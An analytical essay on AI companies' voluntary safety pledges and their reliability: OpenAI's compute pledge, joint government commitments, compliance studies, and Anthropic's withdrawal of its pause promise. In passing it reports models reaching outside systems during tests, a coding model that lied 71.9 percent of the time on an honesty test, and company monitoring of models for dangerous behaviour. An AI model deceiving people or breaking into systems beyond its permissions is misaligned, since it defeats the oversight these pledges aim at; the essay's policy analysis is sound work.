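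Epoch AI notes that Brockman testified OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Altman's wording, taken literally, would commit $10 billion of that to safety work, while the original wording might commit about $370 million. Many people confused the two wordings. Even Wiblin, who read from the original text, introduced the pledge as more than 20 percent of OpenAI's computational resources. The senators also left out the words that limited the pledge.

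Even with better definitions, outsiders could not have checked the pledge, because only people inside OpenAI could see how it divided its chips. In the model, this makes q very small. If q fell to 0.01 in the earlier example, the deposit needed would rise from 139 to 6,999. A company would be unlikely to agree to such a large deposit, and an arbiter relying only on anonymous testimony might take it from a developer that had complied.

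### What OpenAI has published since

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) mainly explained a temporary slowdown in training, but it also described a system that watches the company's models for dangerous behavior during training, testing and some internal use. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the inference compute being monitored, meaning the compute those models use as they run. This estimate is separate from the 20 percent of its computing power that OpenAI had promised for safety research.

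Monitoring takes substantial compute, but this cannot show that OpenAI kept the 2023 pledge. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that OpenAI did not disclose what share of its compute it monitors. If the monitored work took up a tenth of the company's compute, monitoring would add only 2 percent of the total. Monitoring also guards present systems, whereas the pledge was for research on controlling much smarter ones. It would fit easily under Altman's phrase "safety efforts," so the reworded pledge is much easier to satisfy.

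In the same post, OpenAI said that it was investing "aggressively" in alignment research and would move safety and alignment work into its newly secured computing environments first. It did not say how much compute this research receives. Zico Kolter, a member of OpenAI's board, reportedly testified in May 2026 that about 200 people worked on safety and that other teams had taken over some of Superalignment's research. The figure deserves some caution because its source, The Verge Today's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026), is a repost of live coverage from Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. The number of staff is also a poor guide to compute, since the Superalignment team had staff and still reported a shortage of compute.

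### What would have made the pledge securable

A deposit could have backed this promise if OpenAI had stated the base as a number. The natural unit is the chip-hour, one hour's work by one chip of a named model. Suppose the base was 100 million chip-hours, so that OpenAI owed 20 million. The company could have promised 2 million in the first year, then 4, 6 and 8 million in the next three. That schedule allows for the heaviest use to come late, as Leike expected, but still makes a set amount due every July. A quarter of the deposit could depend on delivering each year's amount, in line with Schelling's advice to divide a large threat into smaller ones.

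The pledge would also have needed an auditor with access to records of which teams used which chips and for how long. The auditor could certify that OpenAI had met the year's minimum without publishing its total compute, which competitors would like to know. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI had already endorsed independent audits of new systems before release, but not of how it allocates its chips. The auditor would have to read project descriptions as well as usage logs, because a company could otherwise meet its target by relabeling product work as alignment research.

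The contract would have to specify whether OpenAI must only offer researchers the compute or also ensure that they used it. If only use counted, managers might run pointless experiments every June to reach the target. If an offer was enough, they could hire too few researchers to take it up. One workable rule would carry unused hours over to the next year, but treat any refusal of a qualifying request as a breach while hours remained. Under that rule, the refusals that Kahn's sources described would have been grounds for forfeiture once the auditor confirmed them.

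## Pledges made jointly to governments, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI was alone in making its promise about computing power, so only OpenAI would have borne the cost of keeping it. A pledge that several developers make together should be easier to keep. Part of c, the cost of keeping a pledge, is the business a developer loses to competitors while it tests or waits, and that part shrinks if the competitors have to wait too. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, compares the race between developers to a prisoner's dilemma. All of them would be better off if everyone took care, but each gains by cutting corners while the others are careful. A joint pledge therefore helps only if each developer expects the others to keep it.

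Governments have collected several sets of joint pledges from AI companies since 2023, including these three.

| | White House commitments | Seoul commitments | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | July 2023, with later signers | May 2024 | September 29, 2026 |
| Companies | 15 in 2023, plus Apple in 2024 | 16 | 6 |
| Main promises | Test new models, protect their weights, report on them publicly | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Monitor models, and have insiders, an outside auditor and the board check the monitoring |
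| Deadline | "Immediately," with no dates for particular steps | February 2025 for the framework | None reported |
| Penalty for a breach | None | None | None reported |

### What the companies promised

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. They made eight promises. The five most important for safety were to have insiders and outside experts test new models for dangers, to share information about risks with governments and each other, to guard unreleased model weights, to reward outsiders who report flaws, and to publish reports on what new models can and cannot do. The other three were to mark AI-made images and audio, to research social risks, and to use AI on problems such as climate change.

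The companies said they would keep these promises until regulations on the same issues came into force. The White House appointed nobody to check whether they did, though it said it would "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities." The next administration rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI but left the companies' commitments in place.

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had already signed the White House pledges. The newcomers were xAI, France's Mistral, China's Zhipu, South Korea's Naver and Samsung, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. All 16 promised to publish and follow safety frameworks with risk thresholds and a safeguard for each, and not to develop or release a model if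 they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. The frameworks were due by the next major summit, in Paris in February 2025. This part of the pledge was unusually easy to check because the frameworks had to be public.

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the text, which calls for four layers of checks. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and to stop them from breaking into other systems. An internal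 team must confirm that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator must assess it independently, and a committee of independent directors must receive all the reports and see that problems get fixed.

The reported terms include no penalty and no enforcer. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) notes that the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) reports that it names no auditors and is not legally binding. Trump called it "morally binding." The signatories wrote that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that the Accord was only "a start" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). Londono's *The Joint Commitment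 on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomes the Accord as a path toward an industry standard, though one that leaves other questions about governing AI unanswered.

The outside auditor could be an improvement, since nobody was responsible for checking whether companies kept the 2023 pledges. But each company picks its own auditor, the findings go to a committee of its own board, and the reported terms do not require anyone to publish those findings. A professional auditor argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that the Accord needs rules for auditors, partly to protect those who do the work properly from being undercut by those who don't. Without such rules, a company could choose a lenient auditor, and q, the chance that a breach leads to a penalty, would hardly rise.

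Much of the Accord may also require little change from its signers. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the six companies had already adopted several of the practices. If they keep those promises, outsiders will learn little about what would happen to a company that broke one.

### How the companies scored on the 2023 pledges

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions based on their exact wording. For the promise to guard model weights, they asked whether the company stores the weights securely, has a program to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it. A company earned a point for a question only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that the answer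 was yes.

Two researchers separately scored every company on every question. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 judgments, and the whole team settled the rest. Vague wording caused much of the disagreement, because the White House had never defined what it meant to "protect children" or "empower" a safety team.

The 16 companies scored 53 percent on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83 percent), and Apple lowest, with 4 (13 percent). Apple had only five months between signing and the cutoff. The other 15 companies, which signed in 2023, averaged 56 percent.

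The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, against 45 percent for the eight that signed in September. The two extra months are unlikely to explain the gap, since the second group had more than 15 months to publish evidence. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business was already closer to what the White House wanted. If so, some of the high scores reflect things the companies would have done without any pledge, and the study cannot separate those from changes the pledges caused.

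Companies did worst on protecting model weights. The study gives the average as 17 percent in one place and 23 percent in another, because it scores Palantir at zero in the first and at full marks in the second. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each earned two of the three points.

These scores measure public evidence, so a company may have kept a commitment and still scored zero because it disclosed nothing. Only the commitment on public reporting, one of eight, required companies to publish anything. A company might protect its weights well but not describe its defenses, since the description could help a thief. Some signatories also do little model development and had few weights to protect. The zeros on security are therefore weak evidence that companies broke their pledges, although the three leaders showed that a company can disclose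 something about its precautions.

For two of the other promises, a lack of public information is stronger evidence of a breach. The companies had agreed to offer rewards for finding flaws in their AI systems, which work only if people know about them, yet eight of the 16 scored zero on that commitment. On public reporting, all 16 described what their models could do, which is also good advertising, but only five published safety evaluations. The other 11 did not necessarily break the pledge, because it covered only models more powerful than earlier ones, and some companies may not have released any. Still, the difference suggests that companies more readily kept the parts of the pledge that helped them sell their products.

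The high scores also warrant some caution, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even when a company's other conduct worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organizations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

### Late documents at xAI and Google

A missed publication date is easier to judge than most of these scores. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and G42 all published frameworks around the time of the Paris summit. But xAI published a draft that was largely placeholders, according to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's account of findings by the Midas Project, a group that tracks such policies. xAI published a fuller version in August 2025, six months after the deadline.

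xAI had raised billions of dollars and could easily have paid people to write a framework. It might have argued that sensible limits take time to work out, but the other companies faced the same difficulty. The draft also seems to have earned xAI some of the credit due for a finished framework. Wildeford, writing from Paris, listed it alongside the other companies' documents and applauded the industry for taking its commitments seriously.

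Within a week of adopting a proper framework, xAI exceeded one of its own limits. The framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. xAI then released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 percent of the time. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher answers that the danger of losing control is arguably greater with models that carry out tasks on their own, as coding models often do. The exception counts as an escape clause only if the framework already contained it. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49 percent of the time, just under the limit.

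Google's best-known lapse involved a model card, a document that describes what a model can do and how its developer tested it. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to the public, but did not publish the card until about three weeks later. Google said it considered the release experimental and had planned to publish the card when the model became generally available.

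The White House commitments required reports on major new models but did not say that the reports had to appear before release, so Google could argue that it was never late. That defense fits the wording of the commitments better than their purpose, because people were already using the model while they waited for the safety information, and calling the release experimental did not make the model less capable.

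A similar dispute arose in February 2026, when Google updated a reasoning mode called Deep Think. The new version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework requires new safety evaluations after a "material increase in performance." When the Midas Project asked about these evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Google later said that further tests had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this new model. If so, the public used the model for seven days while Google cited its predecessor's evaluations. If Google did run the extra tests, it still failed to publish them in time.

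### Weakened promises to pause

The AI Safety Index of July 2026 covered a much more demanding promise, to stop development when a model came close to a danger threshold. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI, publishes the Index. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, relying mostly on public policies, research and disclosures, along with a survey that five of the companies completed. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped the promise, and called these changes "moving the goalposts." Anthropic still received the highest overall grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

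Several of the reviewers are well-known advocates of stronger measures, and another panel might have given higher grades. The finding about pauses depends less on their opinions, because anyone can compare the old and new policies. The only company reply that Axios printed came from Mistral, which had not answered the survey. Mistral said the Index penalizes developers that release their models' weights, because businesses using those models can add their own safety controls. This defends Mistral's grade but does not address the charge against the other four.

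Those four, counting Google and DeepMind as one company, signed in all three rounds. Signing joint pledges did not stop them from loosening their own. Anthropic, for example, dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026. If no model had yet reached a threshold, these changes were repudiations. The pattern does not show that signing made the companies less reliable, because a company that never promised to pause has nothing to withdraw. The Seoul signatories had also promised governments that they would follow their frameworks, but each company wrote its own framework and could weaken that promise by editing it.

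### What a cheap lapse reveals

These pledges were unsecured, so a company breaks one when c, the cost of keeping it, is greater than R, its expected loss of trust, staff and customers from breaking it. A long pause could cost a leading developer billions of dollars in sales, whereas a few people can write a model card in a few weeks. A late model card does less harm than an abandoned pause, but it is stronger evidence that R is small.

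Suppose a company refuses a pause that would cost it $1 billion. An observer learns only that R was below $1 billion. It might have been $900 million, enough to deter most breaches. If the same company fails to publish a document that would cost $1 million, R for that breach must have been below $1 million.

Inability is also much easier to rule out when a broken pledge would have cost little to keep. The budget test misjudged many homeowners because a mortgage payment takes up a large part of a family's income, so a modest error in measuring that income could change the result. No plausible error in Google's accounts would change the conclusion that it could afford to produce a model card.

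A document can burden a company beyond the time it takes to write. If Google had held back Gemini 2.5 Pro until the card was ready, it would have lost three weeks in a close race. A framework also contains limits that may get in the way later, as xAI's did when it wanted to release its coding model. But xAI released the model anyway, so the limit does not seem to have been much of a burden.

Some documents are late because companies are disorganized, not because anyone weighed the consequences. But companies take care to meet deadlines that are expensive to miss, such as those for tax returns, so carelessness about a safety document suggests that nobody expected serious consequences for being late.

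A small penalty for late paperwork may not imply a small penalty for something worse. Customers who ignore a late model card might well leave a developer that knowingly released a dangerous model. Wildeford notes that courts judging negligence often look at what similar companies usually do, so a widely adopted safety pledge could help to show that a company which ignored it had been careless. That legal threat matters only if the breach hurts someone who can sue. Serious breaches are also harder to detect, because few outsiders can tell whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, while anyone can check a website for a framework. A developer may therefore expect to lose little even from a serious breach that it thinks will stay hidden.

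A small deposit would probably be enough to get companies to publish promised documents on time. If a framework costs $1 million to produce and an arbiter has a 90 percent chance of establishing that it is late, a deposit of a little over $1.1 million would make it worth publishing on time, even for a company with no reputation to lose. The same deposit would have almost no effect on a company's decision about a pause that would cost it $1 billion.

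## Anthropic's withdrawal of its commitment to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first safety framework of any AI developer, centered on a promise to pause. It withdrew the promise on February 24, 2026, before any of its models had clearly triggered it. Anthropic explained its reasons at length, and the employee who led the framework's rewrite answered critics in public, so its motives are easier to examine than OpenAI's.

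### The promise and its exceptions

Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely modeled on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous biological materials. It placed its own models at ASL-2, meaning they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but did not yet pose a risk of catastrophe. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate itself without human help. Each level required stronger safeguards than the one below. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build more capable models outran its safeguards.

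If other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, Anthropic wrote in a footnote about measuring risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to." This seemed to rule out using competitors' models as an excuse.

The policy had an escape clause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), written for the research organization GovAI, compares the clause across versions of the policy. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency," such as when a "clearly bad actor" was building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help defend against it. The October 2024 version was much more permissive. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then invest heavily in persuading the US government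 to regulate.

This clause was in a footnote. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still opened by describing itself as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, as did the May 2025 version.

### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following [the industry recommendations] unilaterally."

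| Subject | Before | From February 24, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Whenever safeguards fell behind capabilities, unless the escape clause applied | Only in two scenarios that depend on competitors |
| Safeguards against chemical and biological misuse | ASL-3, in place since May 2025 | ASL-3 or better, whatever rivals do |
| Security against theft of weights by governments | Expected at higher capability levels | Recommended for the industry as a whole |
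| Future safety work | Higher safety levels, largely undefined | A public roadmap of nonbinding goals |
| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months, covering some models used only inside the company |

Anthropic still promises to pause, but only for models that could dramatically speed up AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that the model is safe, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until it matches them. Anthropic loses fairly little by waiting in the first case, because no rival is close, but could lose a lot in the second, because its rivals can go on selling. Neither pause would give the lead to a less careful company, the danger Anthropic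 cited as its reason for dropping the general promise.

Anthropic also promised to make a "significant effort" to match any clearly better safeguard that a rival adopts, if it can do so at similar or lower cost. It will not necessarily delay a model to do this.

The company has kept some of its new promises. In August 2026 it published a *Risk Report* that covers unreleased models as well as public ones. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October the company finished building an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons, almost three months early. EconoTimes's *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework* (2026) reports that the roadmap now also includes a policy framework on the pace of AI development, due by January 15, 2027. These promises are useful, but keeping them costs far less than a pause would, so it is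 weak evidence of whether Anthropic would keep an expensive one.

### Four revisions by July

Anthropic's page of policy updates (2026) describes version 3.1 (April 2) as a clarification. Anthropic added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought best. Version 3.2, later that month, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the company's directors, request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. In May, version 3.3 revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

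Version 3.4, of July 8, 2026, requires Anthropic to disclose when it has removed material from a public Risk Report. But it lets the company show the complete report to as few as 200 employees, whereas in version 3.0 Anthropic had promised to show it to all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic said some of the information had become too sensitive to share so widely. It also wrote that it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases beyond the two scenarios, which is weaker than a promise to pause.

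The threshold for automated AI research changed twice in these months. Under the February version, a model crossed the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. In April Anthropic explained that it meant overall AI progress, not researchers' productivity. Suppose computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined gain of 9 times. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 81 times, while doubling researchers' output might produce much less.

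In July Anthropic added that the threshold would not be crossed if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. It also added that models would cross the threshold if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic says it wants to capture the start of runaway self-improvement and has found this hard to define. This explanation is plausible, but Anthropic is revising a definition that also determines when its remaining promises to pause apply.

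### Why Anthropic says a lone pause would backfire

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger from AI depends on what every developer does. If it paused while less careful companies continued, they would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The world might then be less safe than if Anthropic had not paused. Semafor reports that one executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead."

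Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop if-then commitments in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, denies that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would see a pause as an opportunity. He expects that, in the current political climate, a pause would make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" and help its rivals recruit and raise money. He also thinks a proposal that everyone stop is more credible from a company that is winning the race.

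The strength of this argument depends on how much less careful the other leading companies are and how much Anthropic improves their behavior by staying among them, and nobody has measured either. Any developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals can make the same argument, and if they all accept it, none of them will pause. Williams and Freund note that a pause could also be a credible warning that prompts governments to act. Karnofsky agrees that a lone pause might sometimes be right. He says he has privately written down the conditions under which he would favor one, but does not trust himself to turn them into a firm promise.

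Three practical problems made the old promise harder to keep than Anthropic had expected.

The thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic (2026), in its announcement of version 3.0, said that its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing them did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were also ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The company had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but uncertain evidence was unlikely to do that.

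Some of the safeguards also seemed impossible for a single company to achieve. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organization, which found that security against the most capable governments was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect models from government-backed thieves in time, except by pausing, perhaps for years, or by restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

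Finally, the promise gave Anthropic a reason to avoid finding that it had reached a threshold. Karnofsky wrote that there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards were on track. He does not think the company made unreasonable judgments, but he felt the pressure and wanted to remove it.

His admission matters for collateral because a deposit gives a developer more to lose both by breaking a pledge and by admitting that the pledge has fallen due. If the developer decides for itself whether its model has reached the threshold, a larger deposit gives it a stronger motive to decide that the model has not. Anthropic's solution was to reduce the consequences of acknowledging that a model has reached the threshold, but another would be to have someone other than the developer decide whether it has.

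Karnofsky credits the old policy with a partial success. The need to meet the ASL-3 standard led many parts of the company to cooperate on filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. He doubts this would have happened otherwise, though he is unsure it was worth the effort. He concludes that promises work best when they are ambitious but achievable. That is good advice for choosing goals, but a company that promises only what it expects to achieve will rarely have to sacrifice much to keep its promises.

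### What critics had been told

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote in reply to Karnofsky that Anthropic employees had privately told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some said they were ready to pause if they could not secure their models against government hackers. Habryka also cited a public exchange in which a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, answered that the conditions were very clear and that the critic must not have read the document.

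After the rewrite, Hubinger said he had only been describing the text and had always said the plan depended on governments turning such policies into law. Habryka compared this to a website that assures users it will never share their private messages, then edits its privacy policy and shares them. The comparison is harsh, since Anthropic had not released a dangerous model. But Hubinger's defense has a real problem, because the critic had asked what Anthropic would do and not only what it had written.

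Another commenter, aysja, wrote that people had relied on the promise when making career decisions. Karnofsky answered that this was probably true to some extent, but that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what and who had acted on it. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Courts sometimes enforce a promise without a contract if someone reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss. Such a claim would be difficult here because the policy said Anthropic could revise it, and because of the lack of specifics Karnofsky noted.

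Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalls an earlier episode in which many people understood Anthropic to have said it would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. Anthropic later did so, then said it had never promised not to. Mowshowitz argues that the company must have known what people believed and did not correct them.

Critics also say that Anthropic should have foreseen the pressure. Habryka had told its staff that security against governments was unachievable, and that the company would change the requirement before having to meet it. He says they dismissed him. In its 2023 post introducing such policies, which Karnofsky helped to shape, METR had described the danger of careful developers slowing down while careless ones rushed ahead. METR suggested an escape clause for that situation, but a developer using it would have to say openly that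 its own work was no longer safe.

Anthropic says the politics changed. When it wrote the first policy, prominent scientists had just warned of catastrophe, and the American and British governments were taking up the subject. Sam Bowman, a researcher at the company, wrote that it had "misjudged what the environment would look like." Those early conditions explain why Anthropic expected more help from governments, but competition between developers was already obvious in 2023. If Anthropic intended to pause only if its rivals did or a law required it, it could have said so at the start of the policy.

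Few of these critics wanted Anthropic to pause simply because it had promised to. Habryka thought the old policy unworkable and supported dropping it, but wanted the company held accountable for the broken promise. Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change instead of quietly ignoring the policy later. He promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost.

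Criticism revived as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. On November 18, 2026, prominent critics released a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company." The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the February decision to drop the promise to pause. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, and Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute. The organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, which suggests that many had different complaints, so the total does not show how many objected to dropping the promise to pause.

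### GovAI's mixed verdict

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to view it more favorably. They think dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without adding anything in return. They also point out that Anthropic sets its own goals, grades its own progress and chooses what to remove from its public reports. It must get an outside review only if a model crosses the automated-research threshold and the public report omits important information, or if the Trust asks for one.

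However, they note that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. They had doubted that it would ever pause, so they thought less was lost when it withdrew the commitment. If Anthropic had kept the promise and later used the escape clause, it would have had a reason to argue that it was adding little to the risk, whether or not that was true. They preferred an honest withdrawal to a promise that Anthropic would not keep.

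Their most useful suggestion is that Anthropic could have made more promises that do not depend on rivals, such as committing a minimum number of staff or amount of money to its roadmap goals. An outsider could check these minimums, as they could a yearly quota of chip-hours at OpenAI.

### Could it have paused, was the pause due, and what did withdrawal cost?

Anthropic could have kept the promise, at least for a time. The policy let it choose between having the safeguards and pausing. The safeguards may have been impossible, but pausing training required no new technology. However, a developer that depends on investors and new products might not survive a pause of several years. Such a company could keep its promise only in the strict sense that a household can pay its mortgage by going without food.

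Anthropic's commitment to pause had probably not been triggered when the company withdrew it. Two weeks earlier, on February 10, 2026, Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the lower of its two thresholds for automating AI research. It admitted that it was becoming hard to rule out that a model had, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Under the old policy, crossing that threshold would have required a written case that Anthropic had reduced the risks of misaligned goals, and the company had already published a similar report as a precaution. It had also put the ASL-3 safeguards in place. Only the higher thresholds might have required a pause, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching them within two years.

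In November 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of its safety policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written article from a Swedish news site. If Anthropic did this because a model had crossed the automated-research threshold, the old promise might have required a pause about nine months after the company withdrew it.

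The withdrawal cost Anthropic no money, because it had set none aside and no one could fine it for the change. It lost trust, especially among people who follow AI safety closely. According to Mowshowitz, nearly all the mainstream coverage presented the change as a retreat from the company's core safety promises. Anthropic still received the highest grade in the July AI Safety Index. It had also already gained some of the promise's benefits, since Habryka says the policy helped employees justify working there.

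### Four ways to classify the withdrawal

"Repudiation" fits best because Anthropic announced that it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels," which is close to a definition of the term. The term describes the timing of the withdrawal but leaves the motive open. Anthropic may have wanted to avoid losing sales or to avoid giving careless rivals the lead, and a pause would have had both effects.

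Anthropic's conduct under the new policy may eventually show which of the two motives mattered more. If it builds a model that crosses the automated-research threshold while it has a clear lead, a pause would still cost it sales but would not help a careless rival. Delaying the model then would support the explanation Anthropic gave in February, while finding reasons not to delay would suggest that money mattered more. Internal records from 2025 could also help, especially if they show whether the board discussed lost revenue or only the effect on safety. Karnofsky says he began pushing for the change in February 2025 because of flaws in the policy's design. He is an interested party, but the long preparation is evidence that the change was not a last-minute reaction to one valuable model.

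Calling this a strategic default would require evidence that Anthropic was already obliged to pause. Test results from before February 24 would be enough if they put a model above one of the higher thresholds and Anthropic kept training or selling it without the required safeguards. No such results are public. Karnofsky's account of the pressure inside the company gives outsiders reason to check the borderline judgments, but it does not show that any of them were wrong.

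Anthropic did not use its escape clause. The clause applied only if a rival was at or near one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and Anthropic did not name such a rival. Karnofsky considered waiting until the company needed the clause, but decided against it because he feared other developers would conclude they could drop a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. Mowshowitz points out that the new policy permits more than the clause did, because Anthropic can now be the first to cross a threshold.

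Inability explains part of the decision. The RAND finding that Anthropic quoted concerns Security Level 5, the highest in RAND's scheme, but version 3.0 also turned Level 4 into a recommendation for the industry. An engineering estimate of the time and money Level 4 requires would show whether it was impossible or only very expensive. Habryka, who has no reason to excuse Anthropic, thinks that securing its models against governments would halt its most advanced training for months, if not years. His view supports Anthropic's claim that it could not have the safeguards and stay competitive, but it does not show that the company was unable to pause.

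### OpenAI's escape clause

OpenAI had added its own escape clause ten months earlier. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and satisfy itself that adjusting them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

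OpenAI's exception is narrower than the one in Anthropic's second version in one respect. OpenAI has to wait for a rival's release, which outsiders can see, while Anthropic could act on a belief that a rival was about to cross a threshold. Both companies could judge for themselves whether the rival's safeguards were good enough, and neither clause required outside confirmation.

When one developer invokes a clause like these, it can also strengthen another's case for invoking its own. Suppose a third developer releases a dangerous model without safeguards, and OpenAI responds by relaxing its own safeguards. A competitor with a similar clause could then cite both companies to justify doing the same. The least careful frontier developer could thus lead all the others to weaken their commitments without violating their own policies.

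An escape clause is still better for outsiders than a general right to revise, because they can ask whether the stated event has happened. A company that invokes the clause also has to accuse a rival in public, and the rival will probably dispute the accusation.

### A pledge that its maker can edit

Anthropic could rewrite the whole policy, so it did not need its escape clause. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, but it does not have to give advance notice or get agreement from anyone outside the company.

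A developer with that power never has to formally break its pledge, because it can change the pledge shortly before it falls due and then comply with the new text. Some of Anthropic's earlier revisions are examples. In 2023 it promised to define its tests for ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model. It dropped that promise on March 31, 2025, and activated ASL-3 safeguards in May. Also in May, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. In 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and changed the interval between tests from three months to six.

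Anthropic gave a reason for each change, and some are good. For example, more time between tests may well produce better tests. The company also disclosed its own lapses, which few outsiders could have discovered. But every revision made the policy easier to satisfy at about the time the earlier version would have become inconvenient, and a reader who checked only whether Anthropic was following its current policy would have missed these revisions.

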